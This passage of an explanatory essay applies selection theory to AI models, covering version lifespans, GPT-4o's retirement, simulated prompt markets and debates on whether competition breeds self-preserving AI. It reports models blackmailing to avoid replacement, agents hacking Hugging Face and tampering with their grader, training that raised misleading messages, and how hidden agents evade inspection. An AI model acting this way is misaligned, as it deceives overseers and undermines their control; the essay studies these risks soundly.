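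*State of AI* attributes this loyalty to fit. Some customers have a task that no earlier model could do, and they build their software around the first model that can. This explanation is plausible, but it infers fit from loyalty, much as ecologists inferred legitimacy from density. Early customers may also differ from later ones in other ways, such as having larger projects. A better test would record which customers had tasks that earlier models failed at, and then check whether those customers stayed.

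If the explanation is right, a model can survive because its customers are slow to switch, whatever its merits. Price matters too, but it doesn't favor cheap models for every use. On OpenRouter, role-playing games and programming produced enormous traffic at or below the median price, while customers with technology questions paid far more and still used the models heavily.

### How long models last

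Epoch AI, a research organization, combines scores from over 50 tests into an index of AI capability. GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen other models had taken the lead by June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. Epoch counts any new high score as a change of leader, even if the increase is within the margin of error, so some of these leads arguably lasted longer.

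A model that loses the lead can stay in service for a long time. The table uses Epoch's release dates and the developers' retirement schedules.

| Version | Months until the next version in its line | Months in service |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.5 | 12.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.6 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5 (API) | 3.2 | 16.1 (scheduled) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6 | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.4 | 13.9 (scheduled) |

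Several generations of a model are therefore in use at once. In early December 2026, Anthropic had six versions of Opus in service. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found the same overlap among open models that companies host for others.

Developers make the final decision. They retire old models because of the cost and complexity of keeping them public, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic usually sets the earliest retirement date a year after release. A Claude model's death rate is therefore close to zero in its first year and very high soon afterwards, which is the opposite of the liability of newness. (Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, still had no firm retirement date in early December 2026.)

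If every version lasted exactly 13 months, selection by survival couldn't act on versions, because no feature would make one last longer than another. With fixed lifetimes, most selection has to happen when developers choose which candidate models to release and what to carry over into the next version. Lifetimes used to vary more. The three Claude 3 models of early 2024 lasted about 17, 22 and 25 months, counting from the dates in their names.

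People often stop using a model before it is retired. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) traced the use of 62 models in scientific papers and defined a model's lifespan as the time its use stayed above half its peak. Each later release year was associated with a 23% shorter lifespan. At that rate, a model from 2022 would last less than half as long as one from 2019.

The data end in 2025, so they cannot show a 2023 model peaking after four years, and Trišović left out models whose use was still rising. The cutoff and the exclusion would both tend to make the lifespans of recent models look short, although the result held when Trišović analyzed only models above a minimum age.

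Release date predicted a model's lifespan better than size or openness did. A developer can't withdraw an open model from people who have already downloaded it, so if open models fall out of use about as fast as closed ones, users' preference for newer models probably matters more than retirement decisions, at least in science.

Open models can also remain on servers without anyone choosing them. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) counted models on publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a program for using open models. The most common model changed often at first. From July 2025 it was SmolLM2, a very small model, but thousands of rarer models remained. In the later months, many servers also ran old versions of Ollama, which suggests neglect. A forgotten server could keep a model for years without receiving a request.

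### Frozen versions and the inertia argument

Dated model versions seem to fit Hannan and Freeman's 1984 argument for inertia. A bank that has spent three months testing a chatbot doesn't want its behavior to change afterward, so developers freeze the weights of each version.

A frozen version is about as reproducible and hard to change as anything can be, yet developers release a replacement within months and usually withdraw the old version after a year or two. If selection favored inertia among versions, frozen ones should last longer than that.

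Inertia helps organizations survive only when their environment is fairly stable, and in the AI market a better model appears every couple of months. A bank may want its chatbot to stay the same, but it doesn't want to fall behind a rival whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes.

The other reason is that the organization is the developer, not the version. Each version is inert, but the developer adapts by replacing it, as a restaurant chain replaces its branches. Developers have made these replacements routine by publishing notice periods (at least 60 days at Anthropic, and six months for OpenAI's main models) and recommending successors, which looks like a dynamic capability.

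It doesn't refute Hannan and Freeman's claim about firms, though. A new model may be only a peripheral change for its developer, like a new recipe at a brewery. The leading developers are also too few and too young for anyone to compare death rates between those that changed their core and those that didn't.

Some customers want much more stability than they get. Scientists need a model to stay available so that others can repeat their work. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) examined 8,931 mentions of AI models in biomedical papers. In 41.6% of them, the model had a retirement date within two years of the paper's publication, and in 2.9% it had already been retired. Developers can apparently disappoint these users without serious harm to their business. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity to customers who want to keep using a model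 after its shutdown, so a customer with enough money may be able to buy more inertia.

### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it from ChatGPT. Users protested, and OpenAI brought it back.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 public posts with the hashtag #keep4o. People wanted to keep GPT-4o partly because they had formed a relationship with it over months of use, and partly because they thought its replacement was inadequate. OpenAI later acknowledged that some users preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and that some needed more time to move their existing work. Attachment therefore seems to have done more than reliability to bring the model back, but reliability played a part. The posts can't show how common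 these feelings were among all users, since people who use the hashtag mostly want to keep the model.

VentureBeat reported the argument that GPT-4o had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. If so, the users worked to keep it, as the senator did for the paper mill, and the model needn't have had any goal. Meanwhile, OpenAI was selecting against the same trait, and listed less "emotional reliance" among users as one of GPT-5's improvements.

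The protest delayed GPT-4o's retirement by about six months. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, with roughly two weeks' notice. By then it accounted for 0.1% of daily traffic, according to *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models in February 2026* (2026), a summary of the company's announcement. A small group of devoted users can evidently delay a model's retirement, but they may not be able to prevent it once nearly everyone else has stopped using the model.

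GPT-4o lasted longer where businesses used it. Through the API, OpenAI offered two frozen versions, from August and November 2024, and a third that changed whenever ChatGPT's did. It removed the changing version in February 2026 but scheduled the frozen ones to run until January 14, 2027, eleven months longer. Wu notes that OpenAI never released a frozen copy of the later GPT-4o that ChatGPT users had been talking to. The versions businesses could rely on therefore outlived the one people were attached to, which fits the inertia argument better than the protest does. However, this is one model, and OpenAI may find it easier to move ChatGPT users to another model than to move paying developers.

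### A market where nobody knows the rules

Selection is hard to isolate in real AI markets because developers also improve their products deliberately. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment without deliberate improvement. In each of 25 rounds, 20 agents received the same arithmetic problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). The agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts.

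Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, errors cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each *token* (a word or part of a word) they wrote. When an agent's balance fell below zero, it went bankrupt and the researchers replaced it with a new agent, whose prompt was a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. The same model did the rewording, with no information about what was profitable.

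A third, neutral condition had no money. Each round, two randomly chosen agents disappeared, and copies of other randomly chosen agents replaced them. The table shows averages over ten runs of each condition. A founding line is all the agents descended from one of the original 20.

| | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founding lines left |
|---|---|---|---|
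| Errors fined | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 | 5.1 |
| Tokens priced | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 | 6.7 |

The payments explain why selection was so strong. Where an error cost 500 units, an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. The average agent lost over 200 units a round at first and was still losing about 60 in the final round, so selection probably hadn't finished. Where tokens cost money, an agent could use no more than 100 of them and still break even.

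The second market selected for short answers, and accuracy fell sharply even though nothing penalized accuracy. The model does arithmetic better when it writes out its working, so short answers were more often wrong. Across all the agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. Surviving prompts included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

The agents never learned the payment rule, got no feedback and had no memory, so none of them could have planned this outcome. They were like the travelers in Alchian's example, who seemed wise because the travelers on other roads had run out of gas.

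Selection may not explain all of the rise to 94% in the market that fined errors. Accuracy also rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, which had no selection, apparently because rewording tended to make the prompts more careful. With only ten runs, this rise wasn't statistically significant, but the same effect could account for about half of the improvement in the market that fined errors. Final accuracy was still significantly higher in that market than in the neutral condition, but token use was not. The fall to 10% is more convincing evidence of selection, because selection had to overcome any tendency of the prompts to improve.

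Pilgrim and colleagues used one model and one kind of task, and adjusted some settings after a pilot. The customers in their study also paid full price for wrong answers. Real customers would usually notice wrong sums and leave, though they might not notice bad legal advice.

More importantly, the researchers built copying into the market. A company that runs a chatbot may also keep the prompts that work and drop the rest, but its staff usually rewrite them with a goal in mind, which is adaptation. The experiment shows that blind selection is enough to change how AI agents behave if successful prompts get copied, but it can't show how much of this happens outside the laboratory.

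### Training on the messages that win

Competition can also change a model without eliminating any models. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Llama and Qwen, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each model wrote two messages at a time, and a simulated audience of 20 characters, played by another model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained each model on the messages the audience chose. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

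For the second method, the table shows how often each trained model beat its untrained version, and what share of its messages contained false or misleading claims, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Task | Model | Contests won | Misleading before | Misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
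| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

The misleading share rose in five of the six rows, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, which the product description never mentioned. Real people, like the simulated customers, preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 56% of 925 comparisons.

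Some of these changes are too small to mean much. If El and Zou checked one pitch for each of their 1,024 test products, Llama's misleading pitches rose from about 23 to 27, which could easily be chance. Qwen's false social media posts rose from about 17 to 49, which is much harder to dismiss. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading while winning almost no extra customers, and Llama's posts became more popular and more accurate. Winning an audience therefore doesn't always require deception. (The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it is, by setting a 4.9-point gain in votes for Llama beside a 22.3% rise in disinformation from Qwen.)

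In this experiment the messages undergo selection and the model adapts, because training copies the style of the winning messages into the model's weights. Developers can reverse such changes if they notice them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. Three months later, users began campaigning to keep GPT-4o.

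## Would selection make AI systems seek their own survival?

OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after its first retirement because users demanded it, and the model didn't have to want anything for that to happen. People often confuse three claims about AI and survival. The first is that persistent systems become common, which follows whenever some systems last longer than others. The second is that systems come to behave in ways that keep them running, as a chatbot does if its flattery stops users from leaving. The third and strongest is that systems want to continue, so their behavior counts as striving.

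As with organizations, a change of circumstances can show whether an AI system is striving to survive or acting from habit. If users tired of flattery, a chatbot that wanted to survive would stop flattering them and look for another way to stay in use, such as making itself hard to replace. This test does not show whether the chatbot is conscious.

### Self-preserving behavior without a goal

*Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) used selection to produce self-preserving behavior in simple programs that had no goal. In the simulation, a small body moved around a dish containing food, steered by programs that each had only 20 adjustable numbers. A program's lifetime was limited and ran down 20 times more slowly near the food. When a program expired, a slightly altered copy of one still alive took over the body. No program received a reward or any information about its remaining lifetime.

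In one version, the share of time spent near the food rose from about 3% to between 68% and 86%. In another, Shkolnikov reversed the food sensors halfway through. A program that could no longer evolve then steered away from the food, while an evolving population acquired a new way of steering without any single program having to detect the change.

This supports the claim about behavior but not the one about wanting. However, Shkolnikov built the dish so that food lengthened a program's life and only survivors got copied. We can't infer from the experiment how often commercial AI systems face similar conditions.

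### Hendrycks on competition and selfishness

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) was the first full statement of the argument that competition favors selfish traits in AI. Hendrycks thinks we can predict some effects of selection without knowing how future systems will work, much as people predicted eclipses before they understood gravity. If AI systems vary, pass on their features and spread at different rates, the features that help them spread will become common.

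*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and defines selfish traits as those that expand AI systems' influence at humans' expense. Under this definition, an AI system that helped people build more intelligent systems that are harder to understand would be acting selfishly, because it would reduce human control, even if its successor promptly replaced it.

So a trait can be selfish in this sense without a selfish motive, and without helping the system that has it survive. The argument best supports a claim about which behavior will spread. Showing that AI systems will want to survive requires a further step.

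### AI development as domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2025) reject the conclusion that selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance. They argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian when intelligent agents direct it. They compare AI developers to animal breeders, who decide which animals reproduce and can choose docile ones. Even fierce competition between developers needn't favor selfish AI, they argue, because customers mostly want systems that do as they are told.

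Competition doesn't necessarily make AI systems selfish, because people choose which systems to use. A bank choosing between two chatbots would probably reject one that ignored instructions, even if it were slightly cleverer. But breeders often get traits they didn't want along with the ones they chose. Pugs have trouble breathing because breeders liked flat faces, and GPT-4o became too flattering partly because people like flattery.

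Boudry and Friederich accept that selection could produce self-preservation if AI systems escaped human control and evolved in the wild. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry suggests this might take millions of rounds of selection and reproduction. If developers released a new model every three months, a million rounds would take 250,000 years, but a program that copied itself every minute would complete them in under two years.

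### Breeders, ecosystems and the 2026 exchange

In April 2026 Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry argued in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that AI capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. In their abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, they distinguish two scenarios. In a *breeder* scenario, humans decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In an *ecosystem* scenario, selection comes from an open environment and human control erodes. They say that selfish copying in ecosystems reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple systems.

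*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, argues that breeding AI systems isn't safe. A sheep with more wool is no harder to fence in, but a more intelligent AI system may be better at deceiving people and escaping control. The paper also warns that imperfect control of reproduction selects most strongly for traits that help systems escape that control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

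Suppose 10 of 10,000 self-copying agents can hide from inspectors. Each month the inspectors delete 90% of the agents that can't hide and 10% of those that can, and the survivors copy themselves until there are 10,000 again. The hiders make up 42% of the population after three months and 87% after four. If the inspectors deleted only half of the agents that can't hide, the hiders would still be about 1% after four months. Stricter inspections that still miss some hiders therefore make hiding spread faster. But if a developer replaced every deleted agent with a copy of an original that can't hide, the hiders would gradually disappear.

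Boudry replied in the same journal that the authors had overstated how close we are to this kind of evolution, because people have controlled AI systems' reproduction from the start. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered that breeders of complex AI systems can judge them only by their behavior, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry responded that people bred dogs by visible traits for thousands of years without understanding genetics.

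The comparison with dogs doesn't answer the point about rare failures. A system that fails catastrophically once in 100,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of passing 10,000 tests without a failure. Over ten million tasks in deployment, it would fail about 100 times. A flaw in a model that millions of people use can do far more harm than one badly bred dog.

The two sides also disagree about deception. Boudry says that an animal's deception helps its genes survive, while whether a deployed language model deceives anyone has no effect on its future copies. He concludes that models only appear to deceive. Müller and colleagues reply that deception, however it arose, gives a system leverage over people, which the system could use to gain the ability to copy itself.

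Boudry is probably right that most deployed models have nothing to gain from fooling a particular user. But training can still reward misleading messages, as it did in El and Zou's experiment, and a false statement can do harm whether or not the model gains from it.

Müller and colleagues also cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They accept that evolution didn't cause this behavior, but say the behavior makes an ecosystem scenario possible. Boudry supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. He and Müller's group disagree more about how near the danger is than about what would happen if such agents evolved freely.

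### A model of AI systems that design their successors

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a future in which AI programs design their successors and humans decide how much computing power to give each program's successors. This amount is the program's fitness. Each program has fixed probabilities of producing particular successors, and no earlier design ever returns. Programs don't communicate, and they don't adjust their designs to what humans do.

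In this model, fitness need not increase, because each program might design a successor worse than itself. In terms of the Price equation, redesign can lower average fitness by more than selection raises it. Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable level if fitness has a ceiling and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and only ever copies itself.

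For example, suppose a program has a fitness of 2 and 10% of its successors are locked copies. The other 90% have a fitness of 1, as do all their descendants. The locked copies double each generation while the number of others stays constant, so the locked copies' share grows from 10% in the first generation to 64% in the fifth and 98% in the tenth.

Under Harris's two conditions, locked programs eventually take over completely. This resembles Hannan and Freeman's conclusion that selection favors inertia, and it depends on a similar assumption. A program's fitness in the model never changes, so a good design never goes out of date, but in today's market a leading AI model is soon surpassed.

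The model gives little support to the idea that AI systems will try to stay in service. Each program lasts for one generation, so selection can favor programs only for leaving successors. Selection could therefore favor a system that designed an excellent replacement and then shut down over one that tried to stay in service.

Harris's more worrying result concerns programs whose fitness is the sum of their real ability and their skill at fooling human evaluators. If programs pass on the two traits independently, then under the same two conditions, selection pushes both to their highest reachable levels. For example, if ability can add up to 10 points and deception up to 3, the population's fitness approaches 13. Harris suggests allocating computing power by automated tests instead of human judgment. Programs might still exploit flaws in the tests, but they would gain nothing from deceiving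 people.

A faulty test could still do a lot of damage. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares selection on fixed traits with systems that pass on what they learn, and with systems that also search for their own improvements. Searching speeds up adaptation if learning works well enough, but a system that measures success wrongly reaches the wrong behavior sooner.

### When selection favors helping humans

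*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI systems that depend on people. Each line of AI systems consists of many copies that share weights and equipment, so a single failure can disable them all. A copy can use some of its resources to help humans, or use all of them to multiply. After a failure, people try to restore the copies that helped.

If people provide only this restoration, the share of helpful behavior that selection favors is:

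f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)a/(2s − 1)

Here p is the chance of a shared failure in each cycle of training and deployment, and c is the fraction of a copy's resources that helping uses up. People restore a helpful copy with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s, where s is more than one-half. The variable a is the line's capacity to restore itself, as a fraction of people's capacity to restore it. Selection favors never helping if the formula gives a negative number, and always helping if it gives more than 1.

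The table shows the results when p is 2% and c is 5%.

| How accurately people choose (s) | The line can't restore itself | The line has 20% of people's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 20% |
| 90% | 28% | 3% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

Helping slows a line's growth in normal times, but more of its copies come back after a failure. This benefit is lost if people often restore the wrong copies or if the line can recover on its own.

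Rewards in normal times can work much better than restoration alone. Lo and Zhao show that selection favors helping all the time if (2s − 1)B is at least c, where B is the reward as a fraction of a copy's normal growth. At 90% accuracy, a reward of 6.25% is enough in this example, while restoration alone produces only 28% helpful behavior.

People may stop checking which systems have been helpful, because checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefits, so each person is tempted to leave it to others. If the checks are inaccurate and the penalties are severe, punishing unhelpful systems may also select for systems that only appear helpful or that evade the checks.

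Lo and Zhao find that even when selection favors some helping, it may not favor enough for humans to survive. This result depends on their assumption that unhelpful AI reduces human population growth, and nobody has measured most of the quantities in the model. They also assume that copies of the same line choose independently. If all the copies acted alike, mixing helping and not helping would offer no protection, and selection would generally favor lines that always helped or never did.

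No AI system in the model cares about people or its own future. The same selection that might make AI systems selfish can therefore also make them more helpful.

### A reason to survive without selection

Ramsey and Tao argue that selfishness isn't the source of the danger. If they are right, domesticating AI systems wouldn't be enough to make them safe, because an obedient system can do harm while pursuing a goal someone gave it.

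In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that a sufficiently capable system has reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, whatever its goal is. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarized the argument as "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead," quoted in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026).

Suppose a robot sent to fetch coffee has a 90% chance of succeeding, because there is a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. If disabling its off switch raises the chance of success to 98%, a robot whose only goal is to deliver the coffee will disable it. The first such robot could do this, so the behavior does not depend on earlier robots having survived by doing the same.

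The argument requires the robot to understand what the switch does and to have a goal that doesn't include obeying its owner. It also implies that the robot should accept replacement by another robot that is equally good at fetching coffee. A robot that resisted anyway would resemble trustees who keep a charity open for its own sake.

Boudry thinks this argument confuses two kinds of goal. An animal has lasting drives that act in every situation, while an AI system has a narrow target for a particular task. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, explains how an animal's drives evolved. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry, so an internal signal stops harmful behavior that natural selection would otherwise eliminate by killing the animal. Language models have no such evolutionary history, and their goals come from users' requests.

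Heylighen also argues that no computer could predict enough of the consequences of its actions to pursue a goal in the way Omohundro's argument requires, but the coffee robot only has to notice the off switch. Boudry's objection is more convincing for a chatbot answering a single question than for an agent that works on one project for a week, since the agent has more time to run into obstacles and plan around them.

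Some models facing replacement have acted to prevent it, at least in artificial tests. In experiments Anthropic published in 2025, models working as agents for fictional companies sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets. A conflict between a model's assigned goal and the company's plans could cause this even without a threat of replacement, as Omohundro's argument would predict. But for many models, the threat of replacement was enough without such a conflict, which his argument explains less well.

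These models may have been imitating people or fictional machines in the text they learned from, which would fit Boudry's view that models only appear to have selfish goals. Market selection is an unlikely explanation, because no long series of earlier models had stayed in service by blackmailing people.

An incident in 2026 also fits the idea that a system can cause harm without trying to survive. Lo and Zhao describe an OpenAI evaluation in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents directed much of their activity at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

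### Copying, inheritance and detection

Selection can make self-preserving behavior common only if that behavior affects which systems get copied. Developers who control all the copying can withdraw a model that resists replacement and train its successor differently. But if agents can copy themselves, resistance may spread even if no one wants it to.

Copying by users falls in between. If companies keep and share the prompts of agents that last, they may spread self-preserving behavior without intending to, much as the simulated market spread short answers.

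The copies also have to inherit the behavior. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) suggest that regulators ask whether an AI system can become a lineage. Regulators would check whether the system can copy itself, whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in the copies, and whether these can change. They would also check what determines which versions spread and what outside resources the system can reach.

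Suppose an agent finds a way to avoid being shut down. If the method exists only in the agent's working memory, it disappears when the task ends. If the agent writes it to a file that later agents read, the method can spread even though the model's weights never change. Because files can be copied exactly, the inheritance objection to organizational ecology is much weaker for AI agents than for breweries.

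Finally, whether selection favors self-preserving behavior depends heavily on whether users and developers can detect it. Customers would probably abandon an agent that openly refused to shut down. They might keep one that wrote software nobody else could maintain, and might even think it was skilled because it was hard to replace. In that case, ordinary purchasing decisions would select for self-preserving behavior, even though no customer wanted it and the agent had no wish to survive.

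Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on copying or inheritance, so it helps to know whether the behavior was there from the start, as with the breweries' savings. Selection among a model's deployed copies can't explain resistance seen in tests before the model's release, though training on earlier models' outputs might. If resistance becomes more common over many generations of agents that all use the same unchanged model, selection among their prompts and memories is a much more likely explanation.
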